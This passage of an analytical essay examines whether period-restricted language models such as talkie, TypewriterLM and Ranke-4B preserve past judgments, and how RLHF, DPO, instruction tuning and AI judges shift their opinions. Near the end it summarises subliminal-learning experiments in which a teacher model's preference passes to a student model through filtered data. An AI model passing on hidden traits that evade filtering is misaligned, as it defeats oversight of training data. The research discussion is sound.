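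The team therefore compared modern models with versions of ChronoGPT whose training had ended before the year in question. Six of the seven modern models beat these versions, which is much better evidence of memory than a score above 0.5. The team also tried to detect hindsight from the accuracy of economic forecasts, but that test could reliably detect only improvements of at least 8.8% to 13.1%. The estimated effects were a few per cent, so the test had too little power, as did the recall test on TypewriterLM's base model.

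Liu's remaining tests on Lüshi-1840 show that a test can miss a leak if its questions don't cover what the leaked text contains. Educated people in imperial China took a second name, called a courtesy name, and Liu asked the model to pick the right one out of four. It succeeded for 82% of people who died before 1800 and 35% of those born in 1840 or later, compared with 25% for random guessing. The test failed to detect the 34 million characters of court records added to one small model's training data, even though the drop in accuracy looks like a clear cutoff. That model did no better on people born after 1840 than the small model without the records, because court records seldom mention courtesy names.

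Liu's last test gave the model a list of the Qing dynasty's reign names in order, ending with the one current in 1840. An earlier version of the model, trained on badly dated text, ranked the first character of the next reign name as the most probable continuation, although that reign did not begin until 1851. The cleaned model ranked it 203rd. None of Liu's other tests exposed the late text in the earlier version's training data, which contained one late reign name more than 2,600 times.

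## Chat models trained with human feedback: why an old version does not preserve earlier judgment

A chat model's answers can reflect opinions formed after its cutoff even if it has no information about later events. Suppose an archivist obtains an old commercial chat model with a cutoff of December 2019, confirms that it has no information about the pandemic, and stores it as a record of how people judged things in 2019. The check is a valid test of the model's factual information, but not of its judgments. The raters whose preferences shaped its answers worked after the cutoff, followed the company's instructions and had opinions of their own.

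Two chat models with the same cutoff can therefore answer differently. *Global-Liar* (2024) tested the factual accuracy of several versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, all with training data up to September 2021. Every version did worse on statements from after that date. The fitted coefficient was about −0.69, so the odds of a correct answer were roughly half as high. But the June version of GPT-4 lost the most accuracy on these later statements and did worse on them than most of the earlier versions. The comparison covers facts rather than opinions, and it doesn't show what OpenAI changed between versions.

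### Training data from after the cutoff

Some developers publish one cutoff for the pre-training data, which trained the base model, and a later one for the post-training data. NVIDIA (2026) does this for Nemotron 3 Ultra, a model with 550 billion weights released in June 2026. The company does the same for three smaller models.

| Model | Pre-training data up to | Post-training data up to | Gap |
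|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | June 2025 | November 2025 | 5 months |
| Nemotron 3 Super | June 2025 | February 2026 | 8 months |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | September 2025 | May 2026 | 8 months |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | September 2025 | May 2026 | 8 months |

Labelling models by their pre-training cutoff would give Nano and Super the same date, although Super's post-training data runs three months later. NVIDIA also gives a single collection period for all of Super's training data, from 2013 to February 24, 2026. Even the separate dates for pre-training and post-training are only approximate. NVIDIA says it developed Ultra between December 2025 and April 2026, which would mean the work ended a month before Ultra's post-training cutoff.

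In post-training, NVIDIA first tuned Ultra on synthetic examples of programming, mathematics, science, general knowledge and following instructions. It then used reinforcement learning, including RLHF to improve the quality of conversation. In the last stage, strong "teacher" models guided Ultra's training on its own attempts at a task. The teachers have their own training dates, and any opinions they express could influence Ultra. Most of the material concerns skills, however, so eight months of later data doesn't necessarily make Ultra's opinions eight months newer.

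OpenAI's practice shows how a company's policies become part of its product. The *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) dates the model's pre-training data to October 2023 and describes post-training that aligns the model to human preferences. The company does most of its effective testing and safety work after pre-training, because filtering the pre-training data cannot deal with "nuanced and context-specific harms". It also adds monitoring and enforcement to the product. A saved copy of the weights would lack these measures, and an archive of old conversations would include their effects without showing which answers they had changed.

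Five or eight months is a short time for public opinion to change, so the later date may be a smaller problem than the choice of raters, who are not a representative sample of the public at any date. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026), a doctoral thesis on evaluating the values in AI systems, reports that 74% of the raters for PALMS were American citizens and 77% were white. PALMS was an early OpenAI project that tried to bring GPT-3's answers into line with human rights principles. Even if those raters had all worked on the day of the cutoff, the tuned model would have reflected the preferences of a small and mostly American group.

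### How feedback changes the probability of an opinion

RLHF usually has two steps. The developer first trains a reward model to predict how much raters will like an answer, as a number called the reward. The developer then trains the chat model to produce answers with high rewards, while penalising it for differing too much from the starting model.

Write $\pi_0(y|x)$ for the probability that the starting model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi(y|x)$ for the same probability in the tuned model. Training tries to maximise

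$$\sum_y \pi(y|x)\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)}.$$

The first sum is the average reward. The second, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different. The developer chooses $\beta$, which sets the strength of the penalty.

The best possible solution is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_0(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

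where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check this, substitute $\pi_0 e^{r/\beta} = Z\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes

$$\beta \ln Z(x) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y|x) \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi^*(y|x)}.$$

Only the second term depends on the tuned model. That term penalizes any difference from $\pi^*$, so the maximum is where the tuned model equals $\pi^*$.

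Feedback therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results. An answer that the starting model would never give stays at zero. An old chat model's probabilities thus depend on both the dated text it was trained on and the raters' feedback.

Suppose that the archivist's model, before feedback, favours letting office staff work from home in 20% of its answers. In 2022 the company collects ratings from people who have spent two years working from home, and the reward for answers in favour comes out 1 higher than for answers against. With $\beta = 0.5$, the tuned model favours working from home with probability

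$$\frac{0.20 \times e^{1/0.5}}{0.20 \times e^{1/0.5} + 0.80} = \frac{1.478}{2.278} \approx 65\%.$$

A minority opinion has become the model's usual answer. Training gave the model no information about the pandemic, so a test for knowledge of later facts would not detect this change.

A reward difference of 1 doesn't require the raters to be unanimous. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, give the standard formula that connects rewards to choices, in which raters prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$ with probability

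$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}.$$

For a difference of 1, this is 73%. If the raters were evenly split, the difference would be zero and the model would stay at 20%.

The result also depends on $\beta$, which doesn't reflect anyone's opinion. With the same raters and starting model, a $\beta$ of 1 would give 40% and a $\beta$ of 0.25 would give 93%. An engineer might choose between these values based on which produced more fluent answers.

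### Why the tuned model is not enough to recover the earlier judgment

Now suppose that the archivist has only the tuned model, asks it about working from home many times, and finds that 65% of the answers are in favour. The archivist can't divide out the effect of the raters from this figure alone, because it depends on two unknowns, the original probability and the reward difference divided by $\beta$. Every original probability between 0 and 1 fits the measurement for some reward difference. The table gives five such pairs, all with $\beta = 0.5$.

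| Original probability | Reward difference | How often raters preferred answers in favour | Tuned probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.78 | 86% | 65% |
| 20% | 1.00 | 73% | 65% |
| 50% | 0.31 | 58% | 65% |
| 65% | 0.00 | 50% | 65% |
| 90% | −0.79 | 31% | 65% |

In the first row, the raters made a fringe view the usual one. In the last row, they moved the model away from a view that its dated text supported almost unanimously. Asking the tuned model more questions doesn't help, because each question adds two unknowns, its original probability and its reward difference.

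An archivist with more files could do better. The reward model and the value of $\beta$ would be enough to reverse the calculation, at least approximately, since real training only comes close to the best solution. A saved copy of the starting model would make the reversal unnecessary. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that trains on pairs of answers without a separate reward model, leaves even less to work with. The reward exists only as a comparison between the tuned model and the starting one:

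$$r(x,y) = \beta \ln\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_0(y|x)} + \beta \ln Z(x).$$

Without the starting model, there is no reward to read off.

Reversing the feedback would still not give the archivist the judgment of 2019. Developers normally apply feedback to a model that has already been instruction-tuned, so $\pi_0$ is that model rather than the base model. If instruction tuning changed the model's opinions, the archivist would recover the changed ones.

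### Which stage sets a model's opinions

Earlier research mostly tested finished models. Santurkar and colleagues, for example, compared models' answers with public opinion polls in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). Bhatia and colleagues point out that such comparisons show little about when or why a model acquired its opinions, so they tested models repeatedly during post-training.

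The team started from four base models with 3 to 8 billion weights each, two from Meta's Llama 3 family and two from Alibaba's Qwen 3 family. Its 550 questions come from a collection of prompts written by people in 75 countries and cover eleven contested topics, including immigration and abortion. One question is "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?"

At each checkpoint the model answered every question five times. GPT-4o then estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic, and the team averaged these probabilities over all questions on the topic. A shift of 0.10 means the average probability of a stance rose by ten percentage points between the start and end of a training stage. Two of the researchers checked 100 of GPT-4o's classifications and agreed with 92% of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the same label as GPT-4o in 93% of 25,000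 cases.

For instruction tuning, the team compared two widely used datasets, neither of which is meant to teach opinions. WildChat contains real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca contains tasks and answers that an older OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generated from 175 examples written by people.

Tuning on either dataset, WildChat or Alpaca, changed the models' opinions, often very early in training. Tuning the smallest Llama model on WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer about immigration by 0.38, and the probability came close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. Tuning the same base model on Alpaca raised the probability of a neutral answer by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. The datasets differ in the same way. About 72% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral, while 67% of those from Alpaca were supportive.

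The researchers suggest that training on WildChat makes models neutral because GPT-3.5 tended to give neutral answers that resemble refusals. If so, the Llama model's neutrality came from OpenAI's chatbot, and an archivist who later read its balanced answers about immigration might wrongly conclude that the public was undecided at the time.

The borrowed answers in this experiment came from models older than Llama 3, so they did not bring in opinions from after its cutoff. But tuning an old base model on a new model's answers would bring in later opinions in the same way, and so would using a new model as the judge, as talkie's makers did.

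Bhatia and colleagues then trained the tuned models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using three methods. PPO is the two-step method described above, and DPO trains directly on the pairs. SimPO also trains on the pairs, but unlike DPO it doesn't compare the model with its starting version, and it stops widening the gap once the preferred answer leads by a set margin. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer after training on UltraFeedback.

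| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 | +0.07 | +0.11 |
| Immigration | +0.11 | +0.02 | +0.18 |
| Climate change | +0.20 | +0.01 | +0.27 |

The team calls these changes minimal. That is fair for some of them, but 0.27 is more than two thirds of the 0.38 shift from instruction tuning, which the team calls large. In all nine cases, supportive answers became more common and neutral ones less common. So although instruction tuning had the largest single effect, ordinary preference training was not always harmless.

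The researchers found a cause of the small effect in the data, whereas the usual explanation would be that the penalty holds the model in place. In both collections, the preferred and rejected answers usually took a similar stance and differed in length, tone or style, so the reward difference between the stances in the formula was close to zero.

To test this, they had a Qwen model write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a value and one opposing it. They then trained some models to prefer the supporting answers and others to prefer the opposing ones. When DPO training favoured support, the smallest Llama model's support on immigration rose by 0.53. When it favoured opposition, the model moved towards opposition, but that did not become its main stance. SimPO raised support by 0.15. With PPO, the change was 0.00 in one training direction and −0.02 in the other, which the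 researchers attribute to the penalty.

The PPO result adds a caveat to the worked example, because a clear preference among raters doesn't guarantee a large shift if $\beta$ is high or training stops early. The researchers found larger shifts with PPO when they lowered $\beta$, as the formula predicts, but they report that a smaller $\beta$ kept the model closer to its starting point with DPO. The formula describes where training would end if it fully optimized its objective, and a real run may stop well short of that. An archivist therefore can't calculate the size of the shift from $\beta$ and the raters' choices alone.

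These were small models and public datasets, and the results may not carry over to the largest commercial systems, though there is some sign that they do. *SFT drives Gemini's safety properties*, a 2026 post by Engels and colleagues that the researchers cite, reports a similar pattern for safety behaviour in Google's Gemini ("SFT" is another name for instruction tuning). Commercial feedback may also resemble the artificial pairs more than it resembles UltraFeedback. A company that has written rules for contested subjects will probably collect comparisons in which one answer follows the rules and the other breaks them, and pairs that differed in this way moved the Llama model by 0.53.

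### Base models as an alternative record

An archivist could avoid the raters by storing the base model instead, where it is available. NVIDIA, for example, lists a separate base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra that was not trained on anyone's ratings, although its pre-training data did include synthetic text.

But a base model has no single opinion to record. It continues text in whatever voice the prompt suggests, and its training text contains many voices. If $v$ stands for a kind of writer, the probability of a stance is

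$$P(\text{stance} \mid \text{prompt}) = \sum_v P(v \mid \text{prompt})\, P(\text{stance} \mid v, \text{prompt}).$$

Suppose a model has learned from only two kinds of writer on gun laws. Campaigners oppose a new law 90% of the time, and officials oppose it 5% of the time. If a formal prompt makes the model write as a campaigner with probability 0.2, it will oppose the law in $0.2 \times 0.9 + 0.8 \times 0.05 = 22\%$ of its answers. If a chattier prompt raises that probability to 0.7, it will oppose the law in 64.5% of them. Neither figure is the share of people who opposed the law. Changing the prompt, with no change to the weights, changes the share of opposing answers about as much as the raters did in the earlier example.

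*The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent* (Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues, 2026), a study of an early version of GPT-3, shows how much the voice can vary. The researchers tested the model between June and October 2021, before OpenAI had added much fine-tuning or filtering. They asked it to summarize laws, speeches and philosophical works from several countries, then checked whether the summaries preserved the values in the originals. Johnson's thesis gives detailed counts.

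| Source text | Summaries that kept its values | Example of a summary that did not |
|---|---|---|
| Australian firearms law of 1996 | 4 of 6 | A warning that the government will confiscate all firearms |
| Simone de Beauvoir's *The Second Sex* | 3 of 9 | A claim that women are attracted to dangerous men |
| Angela Merkel's 2015 speech on refugees | 5 of 20 | A call to limit immigration |
| French government text on secularism | 1 of 12 | A claim that many people see Muslims as a threat to France |
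| UN convention on women's rights | 7 of 8 | A complaint that the UN's opinions on the treatment of women are all bad |

The firearms law describes gun ownership as a privilege that depends on public safety. Four of GPT-3's six summaries kept that idea, one blamed the Greens party, and one was an appeal to Australian citizens to ask their representatives to vote against the bill. All six came from prompts based on just two standard templates. An archivist could have quoted GPT-3 as either supporting or opposing gun control.

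The wording of the templates may have contributed. One used "TL;DR", short for "too long; didn't read", which people put before short summaries on web forums. A base model that continues from this label is likely to draw on the kind of writing that follows it online. The other template asked for a summary suitable for a second grader, and in French the team had to choose between a male and a female pupil. For the female pupil, the model repeated de Beauvoir's sentence about a woman who freely submits to a man's domination, but for the male pupil it wrote that she does not freely submit. The model picks its words partly at random, so this one difference could be chance. The output for Merkel's speech is firmer evidence of instability because it kept changing substantially, which led the team to run the speech 20 times.

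Johnson and colleagues interpret the changes as an "American accent", which they trace to training text that was over 93% English and drew heavily on American sources. The firearms summary fits this interpretation, since 69.5% of Americans put freedom before security in the World Values Survey, an international survey of attitudes, compared with 51.2% of Australians. But some of the failures may have come from poor comprehension, because de Beauvoir's passage is ironic and GPT-3 was weak at reading comprehension by later standards. The model also distorted a speech by Malcolm X, an American text, so foreign origin can't fully explain the changes.

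The team also argues that documents negotiated by many countries keep their values better. The UN convention supports this, although one of the seven summaries that passed states that abortion is a human right, which the excerpt does not say. The other example, a UNESCO text that obliges developers to reduce AI's environmental damage, is weaker. Before presenting the results, Johnson explains that a failed summary would tell a softer, generic story of technological promise. Several summaries fit that description, including one that begins, "The future of AI is bright".

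These results come from a few runs on texts that the researchers picked by hand, so they can't establish how often GPT-3 changed the values in a text. They do show that one answer, or even six, is a poor record of a base model. It is better to ask the same question in many wordings, measure the probability of each possible answer, and average the results. Johnson used this method in a later benchmark for Google's PaLM, after finding that results from single prompts were unstable. Averaging makes the figure more reliable, but the researcher still has to choose the wordings, and therefore whose views to count.

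Keeping an old model available is also a practical problem. The team accessed GPT-3 through OpenAI's servers, and OpenAI updated it during the tests without documenting the changes. In July 2021 the researchers noticed that its answers had improved, so their earlier and later runs may have used different weights. The version they tested no longer exists, so nobody can test it again.

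## Teaching a period model to converse: talkie and TypewriterLM compared

Developers who want a period-restricted model to answer questions have no ready supply of example chats from before its cutoff, because chat assistants did not exist in 1913 or 1930. Records of ordinary conversation are also scarce. In a Hacker News discussion of the Ranke-4B models by Göttlich and colleagues, a commenter with a doctorate on the nineteenth century pointed out that transcripts of real speech from the time mostly come from formal settings such as courts and parliaments.

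The developer of Mr. Chatterbox, a small Victorian model, first looked for training conversations in old sources. According to *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model* (Willison, 2026), plays by Oscar Wilde and George Bernard Shaw had too few pairs of requests and answers, and dialogue taken from the training books gave poor results. The developer then used Claude Haiku and GPT-4o-mini to generate the conversations. Willison thinks this weakens the model card's claim that no training input dates from after 1899.

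Luo and colleagues report that GPT-1900's developer also tuned the model on answers that modern models wrote freely. The model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6* lists the conversation pairs as a separate dataset. The teams behind talkie and TypewriterLM tried in different ways to avoid tuning on freely written answers from modern models.

### Talkie's three stages

Levine and colleagues did not use ready-made instruction data because it would bring in later knowledge, later style, and modern "expectations of what a chat assistant ought to be like". Instead, they made pairs of requests and answers from old reference works with a regular structure: etiquette manuals, letter-writing manuals, cookbooks, dictionaries, encyclopedias, and collections of poems and fables. The headings in such books are close to questions. For example, the heading "Seed Cake" can become a request for a seed cake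 recipe, with the recipe as the answer.

These old answers don't represent the full range of opinion from their time. Etiquette manuals give instructions and encyclopedias present their contents as settled, so a model tuned on them learns to answer like an authority. The books can also be much older than the model's 1930 cutoff. The announcement shows four title pages, from 1859, about 1895, 1900 and 1914. If the other books are of similar age, this stage shifts the model's style of answering towards that of the nineteenth century.

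The team then used preference training. They generated prompts for tasks such as summarizing a document, answering a request for information and keeping up a conversation. Talkie answered them, Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the answers, and training moved talkie towards those Claude preferred. The method was online DPO, in which the answers being compared come from the current version of the model rather than from a fixed collection.

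In this stage, Claude judged talkie's answers but wrote none of them, so it could only change how often talkie gave each kind of answer. That can be enough to produce a modern habit. Suppose that 2% of the model's answers are numbered lists and Claude prefers a list to plain prose four times out of five. By the formula for preference training, with a $\beta$ of 0.3, lists would make up about 67% of the tuned model's answers. A similar shift may explain why the earlier version with 7 billion weights answered in lists after this stage. Some old manuals numbered their rules, so any one of those lists might pass for period writing, and the modern influence would show only in how often lists appear.

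During training, Claude's average rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5 on held-out prompts. The gain was worthwhile, since the team could hardly have released a chat model rated 2.0. But the team also used Claude as the judge in training, so some of the rise may reflect Claude's particular preferences. The rating also doesn't measure whether an answer sounds like 1930, and an AI judge may be bad at noticing that, as Underwood and colleagues found with imitations of period prose.

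Finally, the team tuned talkie on selected conversations between it and Claude Opus 4.6, to smooth out "persistent rough edges" in how it converses. The announcement doesn't say who or what selected the conversations, or whether talkie trained on Claude's turns as well as its own. Either way, talkie learned to respond to a partner whose manners and interests were those of 2026, and if it trained on Claude's turns, it also learned to write some of Claude's sentences.

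The team admits that Claude's feedback made talkie's behaviour anachronistic. Elsewhere in the same announcement, Levine and colleagues describe the chat version as made "without relying on modern chat transcripts or instruction-tuning data". That is accurate for the first stage but hard to reconcile with the last, because a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 is a modern chat transcript. The short description on the model's Hugging Face page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, mentions the old reference works and an unnamed AI judge but omits the conversations with Claude. A researcher who read only that page would underestimate how much modern material went into the chat version.

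### TypewriterLM's word rule

Luo and colleagues argue that removing later facts from instruction data, or asking a modern model to write in an old style, isn't enough because the leakage is in the language itself. A modern model that imitates the writing of 1913 still chooses and combines words in its own way, so they restricted the words, much as DatedGPT's makers did.

Each answer $y$ in their instruction data belongs to a passage $p$ from a book or other document printed before the cutoff. Let $V(p)$ be the set of words in that passage and $A$ a short list of function words, such as "the", "thou", pronouns, conjunctions and auxiliary verbs. The team keeps an answer only if

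$$w \in V(p) \cup A \quad \text{for every word } w \text{ in } y.$$

Any number in the answer must also appear in the passage. The program that checks answers can rejoin a word split by a line break or separate two words that have run together, so that it doesn't reject good answers because of scanning errors. It also allows some differences in word endings.

For example, an invented passage from a household manual reads, "A wife should not work for wages while her husband is able to provide. The care of the children is her duty." The table shows how the rule applies to three possible answers.

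| Proposed answer | Words not allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The care of the children is the duty of a wife, and her husband should provide. | none | accepted |
| A mother's place is at home with her children. | mother, place, home | rejected |
| A wife should be able to work for wages, and her husband should care for the children. | none | accepted |

The rejected sentence could have appeared in many magazines in 1913. It fails only because its words are missing from this passage. The rule therefore rejects a lot of acceptable text, but unlike a list of forbidden modern words, it doesn't require anyone to know in advance which words are modern. An answer can't contain "teenager" or "lifestyle" unless the old passage does.

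The third answer also passes, although it contradicts the passage.

### Two sets of examples

For their first set, History-LIMA, Luo and colleagues started with answers, whereas developers usually start with questions. An AI judge ranked candidate answers by quality and by whether they made sense without the passage, and the team kept the best 1,000. Claude Opus then wrote a question for each answer, and human annotators checked the questions for later knowledge and for anything that didn't suit the period.

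The team added 30 longer dialogues, bringing the set to 1,030 examples. Half come from older texts written as dialogue, including catechisms and exchanges from Lucian and Dickens. The other half come from British parliamentary debates between 1853 and 1864, with replies in the members' own words. These replies are about as free of modern influence as training data can be, although ministers answering hostile questions are an unusual example for a helpful assistant to learn from.

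A thousand examples is very few, so the team used them to make more. They trained a copy of TypewriterLM's base model to read an answer and write a suitable question, as Claude had done. This copy then wrote questions for a much larger collection of answers that had passed the word rule. An AI judge removed pairs that didn't fit together, which left 287,860. The team calls this second set History-SelfInstruct. The model that wrote its questions has a 1913 cutoff, but it learned what a question should look like from Claude's thousand examples.

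The team trained one chat version on each set. In both cases they adjusted only about 430 million weights, 5.6% of the total, to keep the model close to the language of its base training. They also give this as a reason for keeping the first set small, but their surprisingness scores suggest that the small set did not have this effect. On descriptions of events before 1913, the version trained on the large set scored almost the same as the base model, while the version trained on the small set scored 59% higher.

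The likely reason is repetition. Training went through the large set once but the small set fifteen times, and a model can overfit to a thousand answers repeated that often. The event descriptions are in modern English, so they are an imperfect test of how far the model has moved from the English of 1913. Still, training on fewer examples evidently doesn't guarantee that the model will change less.

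The small set's influence also shows in a few answers that the team printed. Asked what nine words meant, the version trained on it described "gear" and "fellow" each as a noun that, "as such, applies only to" certain things. It described "stamp" and "matches" as words in general use "denoting the act of" something. Talkie's smaller version had picked up a modern habit, while TypewriterLM seems to have picked up the habits of an old dictionary. Those habits are less of a problem in a period model, but they still come from tuning. The answers can also be wrong. This version described a wheel as a disk, turned by a locomotive, that serves as a carriage for passengers.

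### Results against GPT-1900

To test whether their rule had made the model less useful, Luo and colleagues compared it with GPT-1900, whose modern-written answers did not have to follow that rule. From the 805 everyday requests in AlpacaEval, an AI classifier selected the 376 that a model with only historical training could plausibly answer. Both models answered each request, and GPT-4o-mini chose the better answer. It compared each pair in both orders because AI judges tend to favour one position.

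TypewriterLM won 46.5% of the comparisons with GPT-1900 when tuned on the small set and 42.0% when tuned on the large one. With 376 requests, chance can move these figures by about five percentage points in either direction. The version tuned on the small set may therefore be as good as GPT-1900, and the other is probably worse, although the team calls both competitive.

That is a little generous, because TypewriterLM has more than twice as many weights as GPT-1900 and should have had an advantage. But GPT-4o-mini may give higher scores to answers that resemble those of other modern models, which GPT-1900 learned to imitate. A modern judge can't fairly measure what a developer loses by avoiding modern influence, since it may mark down qualities the developer wanted to preserve.

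The team's other test, IFEval, does not depend on a judge's taste, because a program can check whether a response follows each instruction, such as a minimum number of words. On the 263 prompts that suited historical models, neither version of TypewriterLM differed significantly from GPT-1900 on any of the four measures. The version tuned on the small set did significantly worse than talkie on all four measures, and the version tuned on the large set did so on only one.

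Together, the results suggest that a developer can teach a period model to follow simple instructions without letting modern models write its answers freely. The results don't show how much the word rule lowers performance, because TypewriterLM, GPT-1900 and talkie differ in size, training text and cutoff as well as in tuning. To measure that effect, the team could tune TypewriterLM's base model on answers that modern models wrote freely and compare the result with the two existing versions, but they report no such test.

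### What the word rule does not stop

Like DatedGPT's rule, this one restricts the words in an answer but not its claims. In the invented example, dropping "not" and moving a few other words turned a passage against wives working for wages into an argument for it. The rule also allows old words to be used with new meanings. If a farming manual tells readers to "broadcast" seed, the rule would allow "broadcast" in an answer about spreading news, a sense that became common only with radio.

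The danger depends on how the answers are written. Copying whole sentences from the passage would mostly preserve its meaning, but some answers must be newly written, because copied sentences wouldn't need a program to check their vocabulary. The paper does not name the model that writes them. If it is a modern model, it could give an old passage a gentler or more balanced tone without using any modern words.

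The rule does not apply to the questions, so Claude Opus could write either "What did people believe about a wife's duties?" or "What are a wife's duties?" for the same answer. A model trained on the first kind of question learns to treat the opinions of 1913 as things people used to believe. The human annotators may well have caught such cases among the first thousand questions, but the paper describes no similar human check for the 287,860 pairs in the larger set.

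Modern influence can also enter through the choice of examples, even when every word is authentic. Suppose there are 10,000 candidate answers about disciplining children, 8,000 in favour of the cane and 2,000 against it. An AI judge selects answers for quality but scores those in favour of caning slightly lower. If it keeps 10% of the answers in favour and 40% of those against, the training set will contain 800 of each, and the model will learn that opinion was evenly divided.

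There is no evidence that TypewriterLM's judges did this. They were told to rank answers by quality and usability, or to check that a question and answer fitted together. But Luo and colleagues don't report how many candidates the judges rejected or whether the rejected answers differed in their opinions. Keeping the rejected answers and comparing them with the accepted ones would be an easy way to find out.

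Talkie's preference training has the same weakness in a stronger form, since Claude chose among talkie's own answers. TypewriterLM's judges sorted a fixed collection, so they could only change the proportions of what was already in it. Talkie kept adapting to Claude's choices and producing new answers for Claude to compare, so a slight preference of Claude's can become a strong pattern in talkie's answers. TypewriterLM's method is therefore safer for studying attitudes, though the word rule is only part of the reason.

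### Ranke-4B and "uncontaminated bootstrapping"

The Zurich group has published less about how it taught Ranke-4B to converse. Göttlich and colleagues call their approach "uncontaminated bootstrapping" and say that they develop their chatbots "while minimizing interference with the normative judgments acquired during pretraining". This is the right aim for studying past attitudes, because it concerns the model's values as well as its factual knowledge.

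Their method is less clear. In an article about the project, Göttlich and colleagues write that they train and fine-tune their models exclusively on texts from before the cutoff. However, a Hacker News reader who pointed others to the group's technical notes summed up the tuning as "Basically using GPT-5 and being careful". Another reader understood the notes to describe a kind of distillation, in which one model learns from another's output. The group's claim might be defensible if GPT-5 only selected or rearranged old passages, but any conversations it wrote are texts from 2025, however carefully the group checked them.

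"Minimizing interference" is also a weaker claim than "uncontaminated". The group could test this claim by asking a model the same moral questions, in many wordings, before and after tuning, and reporting how much the answers changed.

Another reader in the discussion was worried about subliminal learning. In experiments described by Anthropic, a "teacher" model that preferred a certain animal generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed anything that referred to the preference and trained a "student" model on the rest, and the student came to prefer the same animal. If a preference can pass through number sequences, filtering text by its words won't reliably block it.

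This probably doesn't apply to GPT-5 and Ranke-4B. *Subliminal Learning*, a summary of the same research, says the effect relies on the teacher and student having similar base models. A model trained from scratch on old books has little in common with GPT-5. Ranke-4B could still pick up GPT-5's attitudes in the ordinary way, by imitating GPT-5's writing.

The condition does hold within TypewriterLM's own process, because the model that wrote the questions for the large set and the chat model trained on them both started from the same base. The question-writing model could in principle pass on something it had absorbed from Claude's thousand examples, in a form no reader would notice. The risk seems small, because the answers came from elsewhere and a chat model learns mainly from the answers.

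### Period models as judges

As their models grow, Levine and colleagues hope to replace the modern judge with their own "vintage" base models, which would make the whole of post-training "era-appropriate". They haven't explained how this would work, but a developer could show a base model a few worked comparisons, add a new question with two answers, and check whether the model gives a higher probability to "first" or "second" as the next word.

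Such a judge would introduce no new text from after the cutoff. If its training text covered Roosevelt's presidency, so would the training text of the model it was judging. It should also be less likely than Claude to reward the tone of a present-day assistant, and it might penalize later phrases, because a period model assigns them low probability.

The obvious difficulty is that talkie's base model is weak. On the harder part of ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science, Luo and colleagues found that it chose the right answer 35.6% of the time, compared with about 25% for guessing. A present-day model with less than a third as many weights scored 51.6%. Comparing two answers is a different task from answering a science question, but a model this weak will often fail to pick the better of two summaries.

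Random mistakes might not matter much, because a judge that picks the better answer only 55% of the time still favours better answers on average, and a developer can collect hundreds of thousands of its verdicts. Consistent mistakes are much more serious because they don't average out. If the judge favours longer answers, the answer shown first, or the most commonplace wording, training will reward those features instead of quality. Claude has biases of this kind too, but developers have had more practice detecting them in modern models.

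A period judge would not necessarily represent 1930 either, since its verdicts, like any base model's opinions, would depend on the prompt, which the developer would have to choose in 2026 or later.

The idea of a chat assistant would also remain modern. Somebody still has to decide that the model should summarize documents on request, answer politely and stay on the subject. A judge from 1930 can't supply those aims, because nobody then had them for a machine. This matters little if the model is for answering questions about railways, but more if a researcher wants to know how readily people of the time deferred to a stranger's request.

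The plan looks worth trying for models considerably larger than talkie, and it would remove the most direct modern influence on the model's preferences. Post-training would still not be fully period-appropriate unless the team also replaced the modern partner in talkie's practice conversations. TypewriterLM is a modest precedent, since a period model wrote the questions for its larger set, but an AI judge still chose which ones to keep.

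Even without a period judge, researchers could measure how much the present judge has changed the model's opinions by comparing them after the training on old reference books, after Claude's feedback and after the conversations with Claude. Only the developers can do this at present, because talkie-lm's published collection contains the base model, the finished chat model and the modern twin, but no versions from between the stages.

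## Moral and political questions put to models of 1913 and 1930

Moral questions, unlike questions about later events, rarely have an answer that no one could have given before the cutoff, because people disagreed then too. Luo and colleagues warn that their tests may miss social values from after 1913, and they describe their model as reflecting "one possible 1913 worldview".

The worldview a model reflects depends on who got into print and what libraries kept. TypewriterLM's text leans towards American publications because most of it comes from Harvard Library. Nearly four fifths of the Polish text behind *Wieszcz-XIX* comes from one digital library in Kraków, so opinions that its librarians seldom collected will be rare in the models too. Ahmad, a speaker at a workshop that Göttlich and colleagues organised, argued that digitisation and the dominance of certain languages add to the skew.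 Even a model without leakage could therefore disagree with most people of its time, so such disagreement is not a sign of leakage.

### How much one answer can show

Suppose that a clean model takes a certain position in a share $s_0$ of its answers, and a model with leaked values takes it in a share $s_1$. One answer that takes the position multiplies the odds that the model is leaky by

$$\frac{s_1}{s_0}.$$

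For a fact from after the cutoff, $s_0$ is practically zero, so the ratio is enormous. The ratio is much smaller for attitudes. Suppose a clean model defends married women's work in 20% of its answers and a leaky one in 40%, and a tester starts with a 10% suspicion of leakage, or odds of 1 to 9. An answer in defence doubles the odds to 2 to 9, a probability of 18%. An answer against multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.8, which lowers the probability to about 8%. Neither answer should change the tester's mind much.

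Asking the question a thousand times would measure the model's own share precisely. But the tester also needs $s_0$, the share for a perfectly clean copy of the same model, and nobody has such a copy. A measured share of 40% could therefore be twice $s_0$ or equal to it.

### Twelve moral questions for talkie and GPT-5.5

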